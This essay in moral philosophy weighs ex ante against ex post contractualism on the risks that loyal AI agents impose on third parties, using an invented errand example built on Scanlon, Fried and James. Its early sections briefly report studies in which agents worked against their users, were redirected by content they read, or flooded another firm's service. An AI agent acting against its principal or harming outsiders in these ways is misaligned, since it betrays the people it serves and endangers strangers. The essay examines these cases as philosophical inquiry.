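# Ex ante and ex post contractualism on the risks that loyal AI agents impose on third parties

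## The question: may a loyal AI agent put strangers at small risk?

Ex ante contractualism and ex post contractualism are two positions in moral philosophy on when people may put others at risk. Both hold that an act is permissible only if the person acting could justify it to each person it affects. They disagree about what someone at risk can complain of. On the ex ante view, it is the chance of harm that each person faces beforehand, which may be tiny, while on the ex post view, it is the harm that somebody will end up suffering, which may be death. Philosophers have debated the question for air travel, road traffic and vaccination programmes. It now also arises for AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks for someone and can make strangers slightly less safe even while doing its job well.

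### Loyal agents and the people they affect

A loyal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person or organisation, called its principal, and gives the principal's interests priority over those of others, within limits. A third party is anyone else whom the agent's actions affect.

The terms "loyal", "agent" and "third party" come from the law of agency, the rules about people who act for others. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Everything the agent does within the relationship must be for the principal's benefit, and the principal's interests come ahead of the agent's own. Lawyers discussing contracts mostly use "third party" for someone the agent deals with, such as a seller who needs to know whether the buyer can pay. Here it also includes people who never meet the agent, do not know it exists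 and have no contract with anybody involved.

Accounts differ on the limits of loyalty. Riedl and Desai, in their earlier paper *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), would train an AI agent to be loyal to its principal except where that means breaking the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a similar proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, who want agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the principal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks for more than legality. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the principals on whose behalf Claude acts from the people whose interests it should only take into account. When Claude negotiates for someone, it is meant to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds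 what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect everyone else.

Small risks remain even when an agent respects all of these limits. A contractor who follows every code still puts people at some risk by driving a lorry through the town. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which studies loyal agents with Consumer Reports, pairs the duty of loyalty with a duty of care, which requires reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. That leaves open how much care is reasonable when each further check takes more of the principal's time or money.

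### How good service endangers strangers

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that users of the leading AI systems can already connect their agents to email inboxes, calendars, financial accounts and purchase histories, and that they hand over decisions such as booking travel and choosing insurance. In the paper's tests, agents could work against the user even when the prompt told them to act in the user's best interest. Suppose that developers solve this problem of disloyalty, so that the agent does what its principal wants, and that the principal wants nothing harmful.

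The agent can still harm outsiders, because it changes things other people rely on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of a purchasing agent's order. The order changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash, and if the item matters for safety, it also changes the risk to workers. None of these people helped give the agent its authority. Economists call harm to such outsiders an externality.

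Repetition makes the externality larger. A clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, but an agent that makes the same mistake repeats it in every order the page influences until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. In the example *Data Governance* gives, the agent placed forty orders before anyone looked. *Data Governance* therefore treats expected harm as the product of four quantities: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation, which is how far one error spreads. The whole externality is the sum of that product over every party the action reaches.

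Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use the term "unintentional harm" for bad outcomes the operator did not seek. The agent may misread its goal or pursue it too hard, the operator may set the task badly, or something the agent reads may redirect it. One of their examples is a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods another company's service with requests. Agents now in use have harmed outsiders. But several of the causes above are failures of loyalty or competence, and we don't need a theory of risk to see that a hijacked agent is bad. The case is harder for moral theory when the agent serves its principal well, the principal and the developer have both behaved decently, and some risk to strangers remains.

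Giving users firmer control of their agents would not remove that remainder. *Delegation Rights* (2026) presents an economic model in which either users or platforms control how agents operate online accounts. In this model, user control strengthens the incentive to invest in agents. But whoever invests in an agent's safety receives only part of the total benefit. Unless payments, liability rules or certification correct for this, the agent will generally be less safe for third parties than would be best overall.

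The people who bear the leftover risk usually haven't agreed to it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that the party who grants an agent permission is often not the party who later needs a remedy. Any justification for imposing the risk on strangers must therefore work without their consent.

### The contractualist test

Contractualism here means the view that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The test involves no actual vote or bargaining. To judge whether an act is permissible, a person asks which general principle would allow it, who would have reason to object to that principle, and whether the objection still holds after considering everyone else's position.

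Whether a person can reasonably reject a principle depends partly on the burdens that the alternatives would put on other people. Suppose a principle burdens Ann, but every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily. Ann has an objection, but she could not reasonably insist on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes her as withdrawing it when she sees that the other person's reason is more pressing. In this debate, Ann's "complaint" is the reason she has on her own behalf to reject the principle, given how she would fare under an alternative.

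*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) describes two rules for comparing complaints. Under the individualist restriction, only the reasons of single persons count, so a thousand people with mild objections cannot combine them into one strong objection. Under the greater burden principle, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Together, the rules settle a moral problem by comparing individual complaints one to one, and the heaviest complaint prevails.

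Contractualists make these comparisons between standpoints rather than particular individuals. A standpoint is a position described in general terms, such as "someone who depends on the accuracy of a medical record", together with the reasons that people in that position normally have. A patient's unusual dread of software therefore does not make their complaint stronger than another patient's. The reasons that count can also concern more than welfare. People could reject a principle that assigned burdens by race, even if a lottery would impose burdens of the same size, because of what the racial rule implies about the standing of the people it burdens.

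Endörfer illustrates contractualist reasoning with a simple case in which we could kill a man called Bob to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. We compare a principle that permits the killing with one that prohibits it. Bob can object to the first because he would die, while each of the ten million can object to the second only because they would suffer slight discomfort. A theory that adds up welfare across people could permit killing Bob. If each discomfort counted for a millionth of a death, ten million of them would equal ten deaths. The individualist restriction rules out this addition, so we must compare Bob's death with one person's slight discomfort, and killing him is wrong.

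### Complaints before and after the event

Bob's death was certain and everyone knew he would be the victim, but risky conduct is rarely so predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a large city where millions of people drive every day. A careful, sober driver kills a man who is out walking his dog and who has benefited all his life from his own driving and other people's. A principle that permits driving must be justifiable to him too, and the strength of his complaint depends on when we measure it.

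Ex ante contractualism measures a person's complaint by their prospects before the act. The man in the city had a very small chance of dying in traffic and was almost certain to receive many benefits. His complaint is therefore the badness of an early death discounted by its improbability, and he must weigh it against what he stood to gain and what others would lose if nobody could drive.

Ex post contractualism measures a complaint by the full harm that someone can be expected to suffer, even if no one can yet name the victim. Endörfer stresses that the relevant outcome is the expected result of permitting the activity, which people can work out in advance. If millions of people drive, somebody will be killed, and that person's complaint is measured by the loss of their life.

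### The errand example

Suppose ten million people each have a loyal agent. To finish errands quickly, the agents change shared records, such as those for prescriptions and addresses. When a principal moves house and asks the agent to deal with the paperwork, the agent updates an address register that the ambulance service also uses. Very rarely, an agent doing this changes a stranger's entry by mistake, and months later an ambulance goes to the wrong street. Checking before each change would catch most of these mistakes but would slow the errands down.

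The figures in this illustration are invented. The contractualist arguments come from work on aircraft, cars and vaccines, and applying them to software that runs errands goes beyond that work.

On a scale where a life in full health is 10 and death is 0, the agents might follow any of three policies:

| Policy | What the agents do | Yearly gain to each principal | Each person's yearly risk of death | Expected deaths a year |
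|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | Change shared records without the check | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| CAREFUL | Make the check first, at a cost of *c* to each principal | 0.001 − *c* | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |
| NO RISK | Take no such steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain from FAST is one ten-thousandth of the difference between living in full health and dying. The check prevents 90% of the deaths. Its burden on the principal, *c*, has no fixed value, because a check could take a second or delay a prescription for a day.

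FAST and CAREFUL are both versions of a shared policy of loyal agency, which gives everyone's agents a general permission to favour their principals, including by imposing some risk on third parties. Contractualists assess general principles, so it is natural for them to examine a policy of this kind. Askell and colleagues similarly regard Claude's choices about how to respond as closer to policies than to individual decisions, though for a practical reason: so many people with different needs send it the same sort of message.

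In the example, every person is a principal and also a third party to 9,999,999 other people's agents, so the gains and risks fall equally on everyone. In a real population, some people would have no agent but would still bear the risks of other people's agents, so only the danger column of the table would apply to them.

The number of people matters as much as the size of the risk. If accidents are independent, FAST has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of killing nobody in a given year. CAREFUL has about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one person in a year, and over ten years that chance rises above 99.99 per cent. Endörfer suggests that, on the ex post view, a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1 in *n*, or, put another way, when it is nearly certain that at least one of them will suffer it. FAST is well past this threshold on either wording. Over a single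 year, CAREFUL meets the first wording exactly but falls short of the second, so whether its deaths count as foreseeable can depend on the period over which we judge the policy.

Before the year begins, each person faces a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing 10 under FAST. That is an expected loss of 0.00001, a hundredth of the benefit FAST brings. The check would reduce that loss by 0.000009 but impose a loss of *c*. By the end of the year, about ten of the ten million people will have died under FAST, or perhaps one under CAREFUL. Each will have lost the full 10 so that errands could go a little faster. Does the expected gain that everyone had at the start justify the policy to each person, including those who die?

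## 1982 to 2008: complaints made on behalf of those who are harmed

In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*, the 1982 essay that introduced his theory, and again in *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon weighed a burden by what it does to the people it falls on, regardless of how likely any of us was to be one of them. This is the original form of the ex post view. Scanlon later gave it up, crediting an early version of an article by Johann Frick, as the philosopher Rüger notes, but others still defend it.

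### Why Scanlon refused to discount

John Rawls had asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in it they would occupy. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device to argue for utilitarianism, on the grounds that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the rules with the highest average welfare. Scanlon doubted in 1982 that a choice made in ignorance could replace a justification to the people who actually occupy each position. Someone in the worst position can agree that choosing those rules was a good gamble and still ask why they should accept the result.

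In 1998 he had a more concrete reason, which Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls the problem of ex ante rules. Under one such rule, doctors would pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. The resulting medical advances would benefit nearly everybody. If we discount the suffering by its improbability, nobody has much of a complaint beforehand. We can give this lottery the same gains and risks as FAST, and a theory based only on prospects then gives us no way to distinguish forced experiments from quick errands.

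The example proves less than Scanlon needed, though, because the doctors seize people and use their bodies, and FAST involves nothing like that. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, suggests that the issue in such cases is how much weight to give people's interest in controlling their own bodies, not their odds of being harmed. If he is right, we could reject the lottery and still discount accidental deaths.

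Scanlon thought the probability of harm showed how much care an agent must take. A lorry driver should slow down near a school because a collision is more likely there. But if the lorry hits a child anyway, the low probability of the collision doesn't weaken the child's complaint.

The best-known case in Scanlon's 1998 book involves no risk. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him agonising electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting would not make the injury worse. Scanlon thought we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to his pain. During the 2006 World Cup, Bertram joked in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006) that some Harvard philosophers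 might act immediately, but that the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

Scanlon uses the case of Jones to show that small benefits to many people should not add up to outweigh one person's agony. He also refuses to discount a person's complaint by the probability that they will be harmed, which extends the same protection to people who are only at risk. Both ideas are attractive, but anyone who accepts both will find it hard to permit many activities that carry a risk of serious harm.

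### A victim nobody can name

We know who Jones is and where he is, but in "Contractualism and Aggregation" (1998), Sophia Reibetanz argued that a victim's complaint is just as strong when we don't know who the victim will be. In her example, a war has just ended and one unexploded mine remains in a field where a hundred labourers are about to work. One of them is certain to set it off and be seriously injured. Only you can operate the device that would find and remove the mine, but the weather is bad and you are weak, so going out will certainly give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

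If the pneumonia counts as 1 and the injury as 10, each labourer's 1 per cent chance of injury gives them a discounted complaint of 0.1, while yours is 1. If we compare prospects, you may stay in bed. But you know that staying in bed will leave somebody with an injury ten times worse than your illness. Reibetanz therefore held that this person's complaint should reflect "the full magnitude of the harm" (quoted in Endörfer).

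She reasons that knowing the victim's name makes no moral difference here. When we learn that the victim will be Ann and not Ben, we learn nothing about how badly the mine will hurt Ann or what saving her would require, so it is hard to see why Ann's complaint should become a hundred times stronger.

The mine case is simpler than most risks because the mine has exactly one victim. Under FAST the number of deaths would vary, mostly between 4 and 16 a year. Reibetanz requires that we know someone will suffer the harm. A 99.995 per cent chance of at least one death seems close enough to knowledge, though deaths that are merely possible need separate treatment.

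### The farmer under the flight path

Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, took contractualism to work in this way and argued that it is therefore far too demanding. In one of her examples, parts occasionally fall off aircraft and hit people on the ground. The chance of this happening to any one person is minute, but with enough flights, debris will foreseeably kill somebody. That person would lose their life, whereas a ban on flying would deprive each passenger of holidays, work and visits to family, which matter a good deal but less than a life. On this reading, contractualism does not let us add the passengers' complaints together, so the complaint of the person killed is the strongest and flying is wrong. The same reasoning rules out any practice that will foreseeably kill one person, unless ending it would place a similar burden on some other individual.

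Rahul Kumar later developed the example with a victim who gets nothing from flying. Jeb is an Amish farmer who avoids modern technology and lives under a busy flight path that nobody consulted him about. Endörfer supposes that ten million people are in Jeb's position and that each has a one in a million chance of being hit over a lifetime. About ten of them will be hit, the same number as in FAST, but FAST produces ten victims every year. Of the people in this literature's examples, Jeb is the closest to someone without an AI agent. What anyone would owe him after an accident is a separate question.

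Ashford challenged the broader belief that contractualism avoids the extreme demands of utilitarianism. As long as others are starving, utilitarianism requires affluent people to give up nearly everything, and she argued that contractualism requires almost as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry she co-wrote, repeats her "Stringent Principle", under which we act wrongly if we fail to save somebody from a grave harm, even when saving them would cost us most of our income. A plausible utilitarianism would demand considerably less in a better world, but Ashford argued that contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world we could practically bring about. One reason is that even a rich and just society has to build, drive and fly, and some people will die as a result. A utilitarian can weigh those deaths against the benefits to millions of people, but a contractualist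 who compares people one by one cannot.

Philosophers call this predicament, in which nobody may act because everyone has a veto, moral gridlock. The problem goes back at least to John Broome's article "Trying to Value a Life" (1978), which James cites. Broome criticised the way economists priced deaths from public projects. They asked how much money people would accept for bearing a small extra risk, and the sums were modest. But a government that knows a new road will kill somebody knows that no amount of money could compensate that person. It hardly matters that the government doesn't know who the person will be. If a project must compensate everyone it harms, no road that kills anyone could be approved.

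### Can risky practices survive the veto?

Scanlon anticipated the difficulty in 1998. He held that we can demand reasonable precautions of one another, and that a principle demanding more would be "too confining". An airline that maintains its aircraft properly would have done enough. But the complaint about confinement has to belong to some individual, and if that individual loses only the chance to fly, the loss is far smaller than a death. James makes this point against the ex post view. He says that the trouble of gathering information and the opportunities people must forgo count against the victim's complaint, but will not defeat it when the victim dies young.

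In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) weighed the two perspectives and tried to soften the contrast between them. According to James, Lenman suggested that someone objecting reasonably after the event would take into account what the agent could have known and how hard a stricter rule would be to follow. James replies that these are still only burdens to weigh against a death. His reply seems right as long as we judge one practice at a time.

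The complaint about confinement is much stronger against a ban on everything risky. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, stresses that burdens that look trivial on one occasion can add up within a single life. A contractualist may count the total because one person bears it. In the errand example, a gain of 0.001 a year comes to 0.08 over eighty years, so a person would have to lose 125 conveniences of that size before the loss matched a death. A society that forbade every activity with a foreseeable victim might well take that much from each of its members. It would also shorten lives, since a man killed by a car at sixty might have died at forty in a town without ambulances.

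That is a good argument against a total ban, but it doesn't protect any particular practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that even Jeb benefits from living among people who are free to pursue their own aims, so we should test broad principles rather than a principle about flying. Jeb could accept this and still ask for a narrower freedom that allows ambulances and food lorries but not holiday flights. A stranger could accept all three and still object to agents that skip a check.

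Perhaps Jeb accepted the risk by staying on his farm. Scanlon's account of responsibility helps to show when such a reply works. In one of his examples, a city has to dig up hazardous waste near people's homes, and officials warn everyone to stay indoors. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a resident who climbs over the barriers out of curiosity and damages her lungs. On Scanlon's account, she has to bear that burden herself because the officials gave her a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm, whether or not she consciously chose to run the risk.

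Jeb had no such opportunity. He could get no warning of when to step aside, and if he moved he would lose his farm and his community, with no guarantee that the next farm would lie clear of flight paths. The reply works better for people who take a dangerous job when they have decent alternatives. It hardly works for errands, because nobody can sensibly withdraw from the address register that ambulances use. Even a principal who chose to have an agent did not thereby accept the danger from the other 9,999,999 agents, since refusing the agent would have left that danger unchanged.

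A more promising reply is that bans kill people too, since aircraft carry patients and donated organs. If somebody will die whichever principle we adopt, the two complaints are equally strong, and perhaps they cancel, so that the choice depends on the lesser benefits. Scanlon used a similar idea in 1998 to explain why a rescuer should save two people rather than one: one life balances another, and the remaining person breaks the tie. He now thinks he was wrong to compare only the single strongest reason on each side, because this ignores most people's reasons. In the repaired version, reasons of equal weight counterbalance each other. If four people are on one rock and three on another, three lives counterbalance three, and the rescuer must save the four.

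This kind of cancelling sets one death against another, which limits how far it can justify air travel. Suppose that permitting flights kills ten people on the ground and banning them would kill three patients. Seven complaints of death remain, and the benefit of a holiday cannot outweigh them. If flights save more people than they kill, the additional lives are enough to justify flying. Convenience could decide the matter only when the numbers are equal, and even then Frances Kamm has a well-known objection. Suppose we can either save one person's life, or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thought that a sore throat should not settle who lives. If she is right, neither should a cheap flight. The reply therefore defends ambulances and most vaccines, but not practices whose benefits are mainly convenience.

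### What this means for FAST

The arguments of Scanlon, Reibetanz and Ashford were not about software, so applying them to loyal agents is an extension. The basic ex post verdict is that FAST is wrong. With ten deaths expected every year under FAST, there will be a victim with a complaint of 10. The strongest complaint any principal can make against a ban is that they would lose 0.001 a year, so the victim's complaint is ten thousand times stronger.

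Adding the gains together would reverse the result. Ten million gains of 0.001 total 10,000, while ten deaths total a loss of 100, so the sum would favour FAST by a hundred to one. The victims in this example are also principals, but that makes little difference, because eighty years of quick errands would have given each of them only 0.08.

The check in CAREFUL is therefore required if the heaviest burden it places on anyone is less than the loss of a life. It saves about nine people a year, and anyone who still dies under CAREFUL would also have died under FAST, so no one can object to the check on the grounds that it would cause their death. But if waiting a day for a prescription would kill some patients, there would be deaths on both sides, and we would have to count them.

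But the same argument also rules out CAREFUL, which is practically certain to kill somebody within a decade. That person's complaint is again 10, and the principals' gain is now even smaller than 0.001. So under the basic ex post view, agents must leave shared records alone altogether. A developer might object that the check is a reasonable precaution and that NO RISK is too confining, but by the figures in the example, each principal loses only a ten-thousandth of a life from the restriction.

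Scanlon's revised view might be more lenient, because it allows many lesser reasons to count together against a weightier one if they are relevant to the decision. He has no general account of when they are relevant. He still thinks that the station should free Jones. Even if viewers have paid to watch the match, their claim on the company no longer counts when he is in pain, so there is nothing to add up. But he also thinks that the number of viewers matters when the station schedules routine maintenance. Principals waiting for an address change, like the football fans, stand to lose little, but nobody is already injured when the agent decides whether to run the check.

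A smaller population would not obviously make FAST justifiable either. A village of a hundred people whose agents skipped the check could expect one death in ten thousand years, so no victim is foreseeable if the village is considered alone. But contractualists judge general principles, and a principle that lets this village skip the check lets every other village skip it too. A hundred thousand such villages contain ten million people.

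## 2012: Fried's dilemma and James's reply

An agent in the village of a hundred people does the same thing as an agent in the country of ten million, but a victim is foreseeable only in the country. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried argued that contractualists have no good way of handling such cases. If they judge risky conduct by how it turns out for each person, they must forbid almost everything. If they judge it by each person's prospects, they end up trading one person's risk against other people's benefits, as a cost-benefit analyst would. The philosopher Aaron James replied in the same year with *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. He agrees that judging by outcomes would forbid almost everything, so he takes the ex ante view, which judges conduct by each person's prospects, but he denies that this view leads to cost-benefit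 analysis.

### Why a ban on harm is no use

Fried considered only useful conduct that risks unintended harm, such as driving, building and making medicines. She left aside what victims should receive afterwards. She wanted contractualists to provide a rule for deciding which risks people may take and how careful they must be.

Nobody can be sure beforehand whether an act will harm someone. A person who fires a loaded gun at someone's head will almost certainly kill them, but the gun might jam, and any driver or surgeon might hurt someone. At the moment of decision, useful activities differ only in how likely they are to hurt people and how badly.

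In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), a paper on accident law, Fried argued that a simple ban on harming people cannot separate the risks we should take from the ones we shouldn't. If harming somebody includes putting them at risk, the ban covers almost everything we do. If it includes only injuries that have already happened, the ban covers nothing we are about to do, and we couldn't say that a builder had put up a scaffold badly until it fell on someone.

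Some philosophers have nevertheless been drawn to the second reading. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined playing Russian roulette on somebody who never finds out and comes to no harm. She did not think it obvious that this infringes any of the person's rights. Fried finds such doubts perplexing. She thinks pulling the trigger is surely wrong because it could have killed the person.

A workable rule must therefore specify how much risk is too much. In one of Fried's examples, a city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium. It expects 100,000 spectators a year, each of whom would get $100 worth of enjoyment. If the builders spend $1 million on safety, four passers-by will probably die during construction. Spending $10 million would reduce the expected deaths to two, and spending $50 billion would reduce them to one, but no amount would prevent them all.

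A contractualist who gives the victim's ex post complaint its full weight cannot allow the stadium, however much is spent on precautions. One who allows it with "reasonable precautions" has to decide how much to spend. Hardly anyone would demand the $50 billion, but stopping at $10 million means accepting that one more person will probably die so that other people can spend the difference on something else. Cost-benefit analysts make this trade openly, adding precautions until the next one costs more than the extra safety is worth. Fried looked for a different contractualist method of choosing the sum and found many ways to phrase "reasonable", but none that clearly gave a different answer.

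### One act under two descriptions

According to Fried, many philosophers think they can avoid this unavoidable trade because they describe the same conduct sometimes ex ante and sometimes ex post. Suppose a flu vaccine kills one in every million people who receive it, and we plan to vaccinate ten million. We can say that each person has a one in a million chance of dying, or that we expect ten people to die. The programme is the same, but the first description makes it sound harmless and the second makes it sound like a decision to kill ten people. FAST uses the same figures.

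Fried finds the same shift in Scanlon. He would interrupt the World Cup broadcast to free Jones, but he would let a company build new transmission towers, although some of the workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon's reason is that the company merely fails to prevent accidents, whereas the station would be refusing help to someone who needs it. She thinks the real difference is how much we know. Jones is already in pain and we know his name, but we can't yet tell which workers will be injured.

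Frances Kamm's two ambulance cases illustrate the difference in knowledge. In the first, a town may let its ambulances speed because this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. In the second, the town wants to make it impossible for the driver to brake for a pedestrian when braking would kill the five patients inside. Kamm thinks the town may not do this. The pedestrian had good reason to accept the risk beforehand, but the arrangement is no longer in their interest once the ambulance is about to hit them. Fried replies that the pedestrian is the same person at both times. She argues that contractualists need a reason to give priority to the pedestrian's objection on learning of the danger over their earlier acceptance of the policy, and thinks they have mostly assumed the answer.

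A court that mixed the two perspectives would give instructions that are impossible to follow. Fried imagines a vaccine against AIDS. A regulator weighs its expected benefits and harms and approves it, and within a year it has saved thousands of lives and killed one person. The victim's family sues. If the court rules that the company owes the family money, the ruling is compatible with the regulator's decision. But if the court rules that the company had a duty not to injure anyone, and therefore should not have sold the vaccine, the company has to decide whether to keep selling a vaccine that is as good as the regulator thought but will cause more deaths.

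Contractualists could apply their own principles to harms that are certain and leave mere risks to cost-benefit analysis. Fried calls this a "luxury concession", since almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. She suspects that we react strongly to people like Jones because their suffering is vivid and immediate, and she gives an example of the harm such reactions can do. She reports that after several highly publicised deaths of foster children in the 1990s, American child welfare agencies directed almost all their resources to children who might be at risk of death. They neglected thousands of others who faced serious abuse that the agencies did not expect to kill them.

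Fried doesn't prove that the reactions are mistaken. A feeling can have a psychological explanation and still be right, and perhaps we do owe more to a person who is suffering in front of us. But her argument about vaccines and stadiums doesn't depend on whether we do, because in those cases nobody is suffering in front of us when we decide. The argument also applies to the errand example, where the developer of the agents must choose between FAST and CAREFUL before anything has gone wrong with anyone's address.

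### James: complaints about what the agent could have known

James agrees that we have to judge an act by the evidence available beforehand. For him, a person's complaint concerns the outcome they could expect, given what the acting party was in a position to know. If two drivers take equal care and one of them hits a child, both acted permissibly or neither did. On the ex post view, by contrast, whether a driver acted rightly depends on what happens afterward, even if the driver followed the evidence as well as anyone could.

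James can still say that careless people wrong the particular people they injure. A person hit by a careless driver objects that the driver went ahead while in a position to know that someone in that situation would probably get hurt. The complaint is the victim's, but the facts that justify it already held before the collision.

Each person can accept a rule that will kill somebody, such as the traffic rule that exempts ambulances from speed limits. Any of us might one day need an ambulance or step in front of one. If speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, the exemption improves everyone's chance of survival. James holds that the exemption also justifies the driver in creating the danger, so we could not have expected the driver to stay at home or keep to the limit. It does not justify careless driving, so if a pedestrian dies because the driver looked away, the driver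 is at fault for looking away but not for having set out.

An ex post contractualist might accept the ambulance too, because more people would die without it. James's fluoridation case is harder. A town adds fluoride to its water to protect everybody's teeth, and we suppose that, very rarely, somebody will die as a result. The fluoride saves no lives to balance the victim's. On the basic ex post view, adding it is wrong because someone will lose decades of life so that the neighbours have fewer fillings. On James's view, each resident compares a large chance of better teeth with a minute chance of death. If the chance of death is small enough, nobody, including the person who will die, has a reasonable objection when the town makes its decision.

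FAST is much more like fluoridation than like the ambulance. Finishing errands a little sooner is a convenience, like better teeth, and the danger to each person is tiny.

The mine with a hundred labourers could be a problem for James, because discounting each labourer's injury by 99 per cent seemed to permit the rescuer not to help. He replies that we should treat the case as an ordinary easy rescue. Each labourer faces a substantial chance of disaster, and sparing the rescuer a mild illness isn't a good enough reason to leave them in danger. He does not multiply the injury by exactly one in a hundred. This gives a sensible answer, but it makes his ex ante contractualism depend on judgement about which chances are substantial, and somebody who simply multiplied harms by probabilities could reach a different verdict.

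### Harsanyi's two theorems

Once we judge people's complaints by their prospects, what stops us from adding those prospects up? Two theorems by Harsanyi make this question pressing.

Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem makes precise the equal-chance argument that Scanlon rejected in 1982. The observer chooses a policy without knowing which person they will turn out to be, and they will take on that person's tastes and circumstances. Economists standardly define rational choice under uncertainty as choosing the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. With *n* people, the observer has a 1 in *n* chance of being each of them, so a policy's expected utility is everyone's utility added together and divided by *n*. The observer therefore prefers the policy with the highest average utility.

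The aggregation theorem, which does not use the observer, assumes that each person's preferences and society's ranking of policies both satisfy the rules of expected utility. It also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle, under which an option should be chosen if it gives every person a better expected outcome than any other option does. From these assumptions, Harsanyi showed that society must rank policies by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if everyone counts equally. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, he called the Pareto condition the "individualism postulate". The condition concerns only how each person fares, though it helps to derive a theory that adds up utilities across people.

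A case with two people shows how this happens. One policy gives Ann 10 and Ben nothing, and another gives each of them 4. If we toss a coin to decide who gets the 10, each can expect 5, so the toss is better for both than a certain 4 and, by the ex ante Pareto principle, better overall. But suppose it makes no moral difference which of them receives the 10. The toss is then a gamble between two equally good outcomes, and under expected utility theory such a gamble is as good as either outcome. So giving Ann 10 outright, the policy with the larger total, is also better than giving each of them 4, even though Ben gets nothing and never had a chance of anything.

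This is a serious problem for ex ante contractualists because they seem to have to accept the Pareto principle, since no one would have grounds to complain about a policy that improves everyone's prospects. James takes the challenge from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who asked why Scanlon's theory should not be combined with Harsanyi's.

### James's answer: the distribution of risk

James replies that contractualism and Harsanyi's utilitarianism are inconsistent. He agrees with John Broome that the equal-chance argument assumes a view of morality instead of supporting one. Scanlon's objection from 1982 still applies, since Ben does not have a 50 per cent chance of being Ann. Like Scanlon, James also denies that every complaint is about welfare, so there may be no single quantity to add up.

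He also cites the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi, that a fair toss may be better than either of its outcomes because it gives both people a chance. Ben can object if we hand the 10 to Ann, but he has much less to object to if he loses a fair toss for it. If that is right, we can prefer the toss to 4 each without preferring to give everything to Ann. The proof then fails at the step that treats the gamble and its outcomes as equally good, because who faces which risk matters in itself and a sum of utilities leaves it out.

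James tests the idea on examples from Lenman. In one, 40 people are expected to die if the government does nothing. A measure that protected everyone equally would reduce the expected deaths to 20, and one that protected people unequally would reduce them to 11. Choosing equal protection over doing nothing is easy, since it lowers everyone's risk. Choosing between the two measures is harder, because someone who only counts deaths would choose the unequal one.

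The totals don't reveal who would bear the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 people and that the unequal measure does nothing for 250 of them:

| Policy | Risk to each of the 250 | Risk to each of the other 750 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 4% | 4% | 40 |
| Equal protection | 2% | 2% | 20 |
| Unequal protection | 4% | about 0.13% | 11 |

Each of the 250 faces a risk 2 percentage points higher with unequal protection than with equal protection, while each of the 750 faces a risk about 1.87 points higher with equal protection. If we compare people one to one, the 250 have a slightly stronger complaint, so the government should protect everyone equally. A cost-benefit analyst would choose the unequal measure because it avoids nine more deaths. Considering how risk is distributed can therefore change the verdict, but it may also lead to many more deaths.

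If the government drew the 250 names by lottery, each person's risk before the draw would be 1.1 per cent, which is better for everyone than the 2 per cent they would face with equal protection. An ex ante contractualist could then choose the unequal measure, at least until the draw. The measure leads to 11 deaths with or without the lottery, but the lottery gives everyone a fair chance of protection, including those who end up without it.

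James would keep cost-benefit analysis, but he distinguishes the "bad aggregation" typical of utilitarianism from a "good aggregation" that public life needs. Officials may compare totals when doing so improves everyone's prospects and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks they face. Improving everyone's prospects is not enough by itself. James thinks that employers can have a duty to keep making a dangerous job safer even if it leaves everyone better off, because the improvements are affordable.

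### Whose information counts

James ties complaints to what the acting party could know, so it matters who is acting. For a driver who obeys the traffic rules, the risk of killing someone on a single trip to the shops may be too small to take into account. The same risk repeated over thousands of trips may be relevant to a regulator, who can see the pattern and set the rules.

Fried attacks a similar claim by Lenman. Lenman held that an individual may go for a drive because the risk to others is minuscule, but that a government setting speed limits should meet a stricter standard, because in a large population somebody is statistically certain to get hurt. Fried supposes that this might allow 40 miles an hour when we ask what one driver owes to others, but only 25 when we ask what the law should require of everyone. That would be absurd, since both questions are about the same car on the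 same street.

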